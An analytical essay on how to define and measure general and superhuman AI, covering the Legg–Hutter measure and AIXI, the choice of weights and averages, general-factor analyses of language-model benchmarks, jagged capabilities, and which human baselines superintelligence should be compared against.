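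The measure gives sensible results for simple agents, and its single score reflects both the breadth and the level of an agent's performance. Deep Blue does extremely well in one environment and badly in almost all the others. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter give this learner a longer memory and some ability to plan, and its score generally rises with each addition.

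It is less clear where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, though they say this is difficult to know without experiments. The scale therefore has no mark for human level, the only one the three tiers need.

### AIXI and the continuum

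AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already devised, gets the highest possible score on this scale. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, giving simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then calculates the average reward it can expect from every possible course of action under the weighted hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one.

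AIXI scores highest more or less by construction, since it maximises the same weighted average that the formula calculates. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter built to fit AIXI's equations. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations, but it gives the idea of maximum intelligence an exact meaning.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the Legg–Hutter measure to defend loose definitions. It describes AGI as roughly as intelligent as one person and ASI as far more capable than large groups of experts in virtually all domains of human interest, with AIXI as the endpoint of the scale. Because scores on the measure form a continuum, the report argues, nobody needs to specify exactly where AGI or ASI begins, as long as their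 scores differ significantly.

A category can do without a sharp border, but nobody has worked out the exact Legg–Hutter score of any person or chatbot. The claim that AGI and ASI would differ significantly on this measure is therefore an assumption.

The scale also doesn't match the definition of ASI, because it covers all computable tasks, while the definition concerns tasks that interest people. A system could be vastly better than people at medicine, law and engineering, yet each of these abilities would add very little to its score, because each takes a very long description and so has a tiny weight.

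Genewein and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say their use of the score is "not literal", and that one could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also suggest a softer version that makes such tasks more probable. Both versions require someone to choose the tasks or the probabilities, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

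### Why nobody can calculate the score

Finding the shortest program that produces a given string would mean running every shorter program to see whether it also produces the string. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all the ones that don't in advance. The length of the shortest program, K, is therefore incomputable, and so is any score that uses it.

Legg and Hutter accept this and reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though no set of tests could detect every pattern. This defence is fair because incomputability doesn't make the scale contradictory. It limits how accurately anyone can measure intelligence on the scale, but rougher tests can still estimate the score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only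 asymptotically computable", meaning that calculations can get ever closer to it without reaching it, and they try to turn it into a practical test.

The C-Test, an older test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, avoids the difficulty with a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length and can therefore be computed for each question. The questions look like those in an IQ test. Continuing "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and filling the gap in "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _" (g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable, but they object that its questions are static, so a system never has to act and learn from what happens. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test for "supraintelligence", with language models as the point of reference.

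*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, simplifies the measure by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks. It weights each task by difficulty and adds up the weighted results. Anyone can calculate this score once the tasks and weights are chosen, but they no longer follow from the theory of computation.

### The choice of reference machine

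A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A task that takes one line in a language designed for it may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Any such machine can imitate any other if it first receives a translator program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a translator. A hundred extra bits hardly matter in a description of a million bits. But the weight of an environment is 2^(−K), so each bit added to K halves the weight. A change of three bits alters the weight by a factor of eight, and a change of a hundred bits alters it by a factor of more than 10^30.

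A three-bit difference in the description length of environments can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agents P and Q do equally well everywhere except in two environments. P scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while Q scores 0.2 and 0.9. One reference machine describes the first environment in two bits and the second in five, and another describes the first in five bits and the second in two.

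| Reference machine | Weights of the two environments | P's total | Q's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 and 1/32 | 0.225 + 0.006 = 0.231 | 0.050 + 0.028 = 0.078 |
| Second | 1/32 and 1/4 | 0.028 + 0.050 = 0.078 | 0.006 + 0.225 = 0.231 |

P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q on the second, though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. For AIXI built on one machine, there is an environment where its first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. A second machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine AIXI scores close to 0, and an agent that begins differently scores close to 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even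 one that does nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

One could object that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent systems. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that settles which machines to allow. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how briefly other machines can imitate them, but proved that the calculation has no solution. One could instead allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

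These proofs concern the worst case, so they leave open whether the choice among ordinary reference machines matters for real systems, and nobody can calculate the scores to check. Genewein and colleagues now think that the choice may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from "interesting sources" and training a system on it to make predictions, but deciding which sources are interesting is another way of choosing weights.

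Some critics reject the weights whichever machine is used to define them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. Chollet's rival definition is about the speed of learning, but *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that its formal version also relies on shortest programs, and that its measure of how hard it is to generalise depends heavily on the programming language. The paper notes that one can still choose a language with as little built-in information as possible. The scores would then be exact, but they would still be relative to that language.

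### Can any weighting avoid being arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's wording, and then ask which goals and environments should count. People can achieve their goals in very few environments. Almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or at the centre of a star. People also can't sense electric fields in water. Judging a machine only on the tasks people favour would be like a dolphin judging people only on the tasks dolphins favour.

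The remaining options are to use a list of human tasks and admit that it favours humans, or to try to draw up a neutral list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the second project is either hopeless or bound to produce several very different lists that are equally plausible. They give the example of vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of human thought and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Including it means deciding how much weight to give it relative to the puzzles.

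Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore propose "jettisoning" the division into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They would instead distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles ours, from strange intelligence, which doesn't. A system can resemble us outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only for outward resemblance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is more honest to use people openly as the standard than to do so implicitly through a supposedly objective scale.

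Their premise is convincing, but it doesn't support such a drastic conclusion. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem, since no basket of goods is uniquely correct. A pensioner and a student buy different things, so prices may rise by 2% for one and 3% for the other. Statisticians who use different baskets may disagree about which of two years had more inflation, but if every price rises tenfold, any basket will show it. Arbitrary weights make precise figures and close comparisons unreliable, but extreme differences can still be recognized. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make such a comparison themselves when they say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

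Strangeness also can't replace the old terms. A program that is hopeless at nearly everything could be as strange as a machine that outthinks every scientist, and most people would want to know which of the two they were dealing with.

### Same scores, different averages

Even if everyone agrees on which three abilities to measure and counts them equally, the ranking can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose system A gets 95, 95 and 20 out of 100, and system B gets 65, 65 and 65. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by three, puts A ahead by 70 to 65. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, puts B ahead by 65 to about 56.5. The rankings differ because the arithmetic mean lets A's two high scores make up for its low one much more than the geometric mean does. With the geometric mean, a zero on any ability makes the whole result zero.

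Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as two cases of one formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The number p determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more and gives A a score of 42. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score on the list. Fourati's own measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than using a single value.

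Fourati applied this to a set of scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for ten broad abilities, including mathematics, memory, vision and speed. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, have an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of about zero. Fourati's measure gives 24%. Most of the drop comes from a score of zero for storing long-term memories. The same ten scores can therefore place the model above the halfway mark or near the bottom of the scale, depending on how they are combined.

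The choice of mean can also change which of two models ranks higher. Fourati lists the results of several late-2025 models on 17 tests, including science questions, programming and reading a computer screen. GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, by 58.2 to 56.5, but loses on the geometric mean, by 39.7 to 42.3. It loses mainly because of the screen-reading test, where it scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2.

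Fourati argues for the stricter averages on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. But the right average depends on what the system is for. Fourati's argument is good for a system that runs a building project alone, which needs to plan, remember and notice mistakes. Excellent planning won't help if the system forgets what it ordered. The argument is poor where people can divide the work, since a firm could give A the tasks it does superbly and send the rest to someone else.

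The stricter averages also depend on how zeros are handled. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole average to zero. A replacement ten thousand times larger would still be at most 1% of full marks, but it would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 40%. Averaging over several rules reduces the effect of such choices but doesn't eliminate it, since someone still has to choose the range, here −1 to 1. Fourati recommends looking at the whole curve and says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

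### Being better at everything

Some systems can be ranked without choosing weights or an average. A system C that scores 97, 96 and 70 dominates A and B, meaning that it beats both on all three abilities. It therefore ranks above them on both means and under any weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the rule used.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds a definition on a similar idea. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. This ranks systems without weighting the tasks, but it leaves many pairs unranked, because neither system is more adaptable if each can do something the other can't.

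Dominance is easy to lose. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 tests in Fourati's paper. It beat GPT-5.1 on 16 and lost the other, a programming test, by 76.2 to 76.3. That gap could easily be luck, but it was enough to break the dominance. Adding more tests creates more chances for this to happen.

Leike and Hutter proved that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. If two agents behave differently, there is a first situation where they choose different actions. Some environment leads to that situation, then gives one agent full reward forever and the other nothing. A second environment does the reverse. Even AIXI, which has the highest possible average, does not dominate an agent that does nothing. So a machine can be better than people at everything only on a limited list of environments.

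This suggests a reply to the objections about scales. On the strictest reading, a superintelligence is a system that is better than people at every cognitive task on the list. Such a system would rank above people whatever weights, average or reference machine were chosen. The category would then be coherent even if every proof and argument above is correct, provided people agree on what goes on the list. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is of this type.

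Bostrom's definition is looser, but its two qualifications bring back the old difficulties. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, so someone has to decide how many are too many. Suppose a system beats people in nine domains out of ten and fails only in social skill, which may sound like virtually all. If someone else divides social skill into persuasion, negotiation, teaching and comforting people, the same system succeeds in only nine domains out of thirteen. Dividing a domain gives it more weight in the count. The importance of the exceptions matters too, since being unable to judge wine is a less serious failing in a machine than being unable to foresee the consequences of its actions.

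Deciding whether one score "greatly exceeds" another requires units. Dominance depends only on which score is higher, so stretching or squeezing the scales doesn't affect it, but does change the size of a lead. C's two-point lead over A on the first ability seems small, but C makes three mistakes where A makes five, a reduction of 40%. If the maximum score is 100, nobody can be more than five points ahead of A, however good they are. There is also no common unit for deciding whether a lead in chess is as great as a lead in diagnosing illness.

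Both problems are manageable in extreme cases. Yudkowsky's scheme grades each domain separately, so people can use whatever units suit the domain, such as games won, hours saved or patients correctly diagnosed. If a system were far ahead on all of these measures, and its only failures were ones that nobody cared about, people who divided up the domains differently would still agree that it was superintelligent. But they could not say that it was twice as intelligent as a person, or halfway from AGI to AIXI, because both statements require a single scale.

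This reply works less well for general AI at "about human level" than for superintelligence. Dominance ranks a system above people if it is better at everything on the list and below them if it is worse at everything, but it cannot rank a system that is far better at some things and far worse at others, the kind that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system. Judging such a system to be at about human level overall requires first deciding how much each ability counts.

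## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

The choice of weights matters less if abilities rise together. If the systems that were best at mathematics were also best at law, programming and reading charts, almost any weighting would rank them the same way. Psychologists have asked this question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers have now applied the same analysis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions) as a test.

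### Extracting a general factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. Researchers first rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1, so that a test marked out of 20 counts as much as one marked out of 500. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if the score on one doesn't help predict the score on the other. Finally, they find the weighted total of all the tests that varies most from one test-taker to the next, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this total the first principal component, and it commonly serves as the general factor. Its strength is the share of all the variation in the table that it accounts for.

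If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 62.5% of the variance in scores. It would still account for 25% if the tests were uncorrelated, so its share can look large just because there are few tests. In people, the first component usually accounts for 40–60%.

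A large share doesn't prove that there is a single underlying ability. Suppose a mind consists of 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will have about 25 skills in common, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Four such tests give a general factor that accounts for 62.5% of the variance, even though none of the 100 skills is general. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of objection to Spearman in 1916. The correlations could also arise because abilities help one another develop, as when reading builds the vocabulary that makes further reading easier.

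*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes those scores. A shared factor in language models' scores could also arise because the models learn from much the same Internet text, and because their developers know the popular benchmarks and train with them in mind.

### What the scores of language models have in common

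Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

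Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and new models are seldom tested on the old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

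That figure is partly an effect of age. If children from five to fifteen took tests of spelling, arithmetic and long jump, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. Newer models are likewise better at nearly everything. Krakauer removed the part of each score that a straight-line trend in release date could predict, and the first component still accounted for 77%. So among models released at about the same time, those that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others. But this correction doesn't remove differences in size and budget. An expensive model may beat a cheap one from the same month on every test even if no single capacity explains the difference.

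Krakauer's title refers to a change over time, measured on four of the five benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that abilities then began to separate into depth of search, where reasoning models excel, and breadth of recall, but says that the data can't confirm this split. The data cover only four models, which is far too few. With four models and four tests, even random numbers would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance.

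A fall from 92% to 77% on the five core benchmarks is better supported, because it compares two periods with seven models each. Krakauer attributes it to laboratories that had begun to specialise. But it may simply reflect higher scores. The average rose from 59% to 80% over the same two periods, so the later models had less room to differ, and a benchmark on which every model scores near the maximum tends to correlate weakly with the others. Similarly, height and weight correlate less among professional basketball players than among people in general, because the players are all tall.

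Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. This inference is weak because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor. Removing it therefore leaves little more than each model's scores relative to its own average, and no model can score above its own average on every benchmark. Five equally variable scores that must sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The grouping of the benchmarks may still be meaningful, since competition mathematics still groups with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

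The research group Epoch AI relies on the same regularity in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The index works well as long as one factor dominates, but it can't reveal a model's particular weaknesses because it predicts all of a model's scores from a single capability value.

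### Rising together and still jagged

A strong general factor across models does not mean that AI has the balanced, all-round ability people call general intelligence, as a small invented example shows.

| | Algebra | Programming | Counting objects in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 65 | 55 | 35 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Typical adult | 50 | 5 | 98 |

Each model scores 25 points higher than the one before on every test. All the correlations between tests are therefore exactly 1, and the general factor accounts for 100% of the variance among the models. Yet Model 3 is far better than the adult at two of the tasks and far worse at the third. The general factor doesn't reflect this because the first step of the calculation rescales every column to an average of 0, which discards the information about which tests are harder for the models, and because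 the calculation leaves out the adult's scores.

The general factor means that a better model tends to be better at most things, but current systems still don't have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. They are jagged, which means that they have superhuman strengths alongside weaknesses that few people share. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

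*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) found both a shared factor and jaggedness in the same data. The study gave 30 versions of 19 language models open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, and counted the distinct, coherent ideas each version produced before it began to repeat itself or stopped making sense. Scores for scientific ideas correlated at 0.76 with scores on a similar test of general creativity. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, did well in the physics of solids and liquids and worse in nanoscience, while a version of Anthropic's Claude did best in neuroscience and worse in fundamental physics. The best models also varied most from one question to the next, partly because a weaker model that averages three ideas per question has little room to vary.

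### Famous theorems and coffee mugs

By late 2026, AI's strengths had become extreme. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, though a few years earlier people had mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of these open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced.

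Even this strength is uneven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them. The model produced nothing publishable on about nine problems in ten. OpenAI presented 63% of the released results as complete solutions. The successes don't come from one easy kind of problem, since only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than proofs of general statements.

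AI systems still get some simple questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

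The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter standard. If its errors had been random, it would have got sixteen in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power 16). It did better because its errors cluster on a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. Yet it could answer at least one variant in every group, so its failures are narrow gaps in an ability it otherwise has.

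About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. A high share was likely because 58% of the questions include images, but longer reasoning also helped much less with vision than with symbols. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on the stricter standard rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also shows consistent weaknesses.

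People make mistakes on these questions too. Individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, which is worse than the best models on a single try. Nobody asked the testers to answer the same question twice, so we don't know how consistent people are. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates don't represent everyday use.

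The better evidence of jaggedness is that the kinds of question people found hard tended to be easy for the models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did some of their worst work on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Human ability therefore also looks jagged when compared with the models'.

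Unevenness also appears within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model). These rates mean that "can do AI research" is too coarse a description of an ability. They alone don't establish jaggedness, since people may also find the programming harder than the checks.

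### Which tier would this be?

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the three tiers. It learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but scores below 50% on a test of professional tasks. On Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, it is right 96.8% of the time on one try, and 83.4% of the time when it has to be right sixteen times in a row.

The three categories can only place a system whose abilities are all at roughly the same level, and Astra's are not. It isn't narrow AI, because contracts, biology, video games and coffee mugs don't belong to any one small family of tasks. It isn't a superintelligence either, because its results on office work and simple pictures are too weak. That leaves general AI, the tier for broad systems at about human level. If "about human level" means close to human level on each task, Astra is too good at some tasks and too bad at others. If it means at least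 human level on each task, Astra's weaknesses rule it out. If it means human level on average, the answer depends on how much weight each task gets.

Progress may not fix the problem. Suppose developers repair Astra's weaknesses one by one while its strengths keep growing. When its last weakness reaches human level, Astra will be at least as good as people at everything on the list and far better at much of it. It will never have been at about human level on the whole list at once. If people wait for a system that matches them evenly before worrying about one that surpasses them, that stage may never come.

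### Why are they jagged?

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute uneven progress across abilities to the training data. Models learn mostly from what people write and do, which leaves out much of the thinking behind it. For example, people rarely write down how they noticed that a plan was failing and changed course. Mineault and colleagues argue that such abilities are poorly represented in the data and in the benchmarks that companies try to improve on, so progress on them stalls.

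One example is a small web application for practising chess endgames. Leading models from late 2025 could program a board with draggable pieces, which a novice might struggle to do. But they often set up illegal positions, such as one where Black is in check and it is White's turn, even though the program already included a chess library that could have caught the error. A human novice would probably have checked that the puzzles worked.

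This explanation fits planning and self-monitoring better than vision. Mineault and colleagues adopt a classification that lists visual perception among the abilities AI has largely mastered, yet perception caused most of the errors in Kelly and colleagues' test. The Internet has plenty of pictures, though it may have too few with captions that say exactly how many keys are on the ring and which one lies on top. A shortage of such captions is a narrower claim about missing data.

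A second explanation is that training builds only the parts of an ability that the goal rewards. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, demonstrated this by training very small networks to predict what comes next in an artificial game. Each round produces five totals, but only the first matters for the prediction. A simple program could read the first total from the networks' internal states 97–98% of the time, and the others 5–10% of the time. The networks had therefore learned to predict well without learning to add up all five. Their average error was close to zero, but on some specially constructed sequences their predicted probabilities were off by about a quarter. Tsiokos leaves open whether the same holds for large models.

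Under both explanations, a model should become good in areas where examples are plentiful or success is easy to reward. These may not be the areas where evolution and childhood made people good. Mathematics is well suited to training because a computer can check a proof.

### Will the gaps close?

Theory gives some support to the view that jaggedness will last. Gans imagines all tasks arranged along a line, with an AI system's points of reliable knowledge scattered over it at random. The system has to guess in the gaps, and it guesses worse in the middle of a wide gap. He compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans sag and make up 80% of the distance. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance. In Gans's model, a larger AI system is likewise more reliable on average but just as uneven.

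But whether a system is uneven matters less than whether its weak points are good enough. If a span is safe up to 6 metres, the first bridge is dangerous for most of its length and the second is safe throughout, though their proportions are identical. The same is nearly true of Gans's full model, where the gaps vary at random. If λ is the number of knowledge points per unit of length, the share of tasks that fall in gaps longer than L is

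(1 + λL) × e^(−λL).

With an average gap of 5 and a limit of 6, about 66% of tasks fall in gaps that are too long. Doubling the number of points reduces this to 31%, a second doubling to 5%, and a third to less than 0.1%. The share never reaches zero, but a definition of superintelligence that requires only "virtually all" domains can still be met.

This optimistic result depends on new knowledge being equally likely to appear in any area. If it appears mostly where examples are already plentiful, as Mineault and colleagues believe, the wide gaps stay wide. The disagreement over whether jaggedness will last is largely about where new knowledge will appear.

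Mineault and colleagues conclude that AI models make fewer mistakes than before but still lack the human ability to notice and recover from them. Their evidence is the ratio of the task length that a model completes 80% of the time to the length it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, this ratio would be about 0.32. For GPT-4 and its successors it is about 0.2, which means that their success falls off a little more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would imply. For people it is 0.04, which means a much slower decline. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. The ratio is only indirect evidence of an ability to recover from mistakes, however, because it would also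 be low for people if some of them had the skills for a job and could finish it at any length, while others lacked them and failed early.

Models do worst on visual questions, and their gains there are evidence that the gaps between abilities are closing. On Kelly and colleagues' stricter standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% in vision and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Both model lines improved less in mathematics, where they had less room to improve. Two pairs of models on one test are too few to establish a trend, but they show that an obvious weakness can shrink quickly from one version to the next.

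Rapid progress has also tested forecasts that AI's abilities will stay jagged. Epoch AI titled an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time". When the interviewers asked for the hardest problem AI could solve, Litt said a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was a good baseline. The results of autumn 2026 went far beyond that. They don't refute the forecast, since a model that solves one famous problem and makes no progress on the next nine is still jagged. But AI's remaining weaknesses in mathematics are now on problems that no person has solved either.

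Combining models is another way to make their abilities more even. Mathur and colleagues had several models with different strengths build on one another's ideas, and the group produced more valid ideas than any single member. Tools can also help, as when a model that miscounts letters writes a short program to count them. Whether a system is jagged therefore depends partly on what counts as part of the system. A language model alone may fail at a task that it can do with a calculator, a search engine and other models, and people usually work with such help too.

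## Superhuman compared with whom, and at what?

Whether a machine is superhuman depends heavily on which people it has to beat and what help they may have. For example, in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by two games to one. He lost the first game and then won twice by avoiding fights, according to a South Korean newspaper report, 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

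Shin began every game against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, so his win doesn't show that people are better at Go than machines. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts this advantage at about 17 points, and he won the second game by only four and a half. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Without a handicap, Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to an AI program in 2016, and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017.

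A machine's performance also depends on how much time it has. KataGo combines a neural network's suggestions with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one version plays like a top-100 European player without search, and much better than any human with 4,096 search steps per move. Whether a system counts as superhuman can also depend on cost. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people in ARC Prize's games, but its best run cost thousands of times as much as the electricity a human brain would use.

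"Exceeds humans" therefore does not specify which people, with which tools, in how much time, at what cost, on which tasks or by what margin.

### Which people?

The lowest baseline in common use is the median adult. Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. Choosing the median adult provides one, but the median adult's performance on specialised tasks is close to zero. Most adults can't read a chest X-ray or interpret at a trial in Hungarian, so a system could do better than the median adult in nearly every profession and still not be competent enough to work in any of them.

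Experts are a better baseline for an employer deciding whether to use the machine. The best individual is a harder standard, used in Good's definition ("any man however clever") and Bostrom's from 1998. Since nobody is best at everything, a machine that meets this standard in every field has to beat many different people, each at their own speciality. A machine that came second in every field would fail this test, though nobody has ever been that good at so many things.

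How much an organisation adds depends on the task. No individual could design and build an airliner, but in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by defining a human collective's performance as the best result that well-coordinated people, recruited from the whole human population, could achieve. That result may come from one brilliant person or from a group of the ideal size, so a collective in this sense is never worse than its best member.

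All of humanity is the highest baseline. It is hard to apply because humanity never works on a single task and includes everyone who builds AI.

### Tens of thousands of experts and ten years

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind require an ASI to reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural resources (such as textbooks) of 2010. The ASI should also take less time than the group, perhaps a tenth as long or less. Twenty thousand experts, for example, would put in 200,000 years of skilled work, and the ASI would have to do better in about one year. Such a group is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, and the ASI has to outperform groups like this at virtually every task that interests people.

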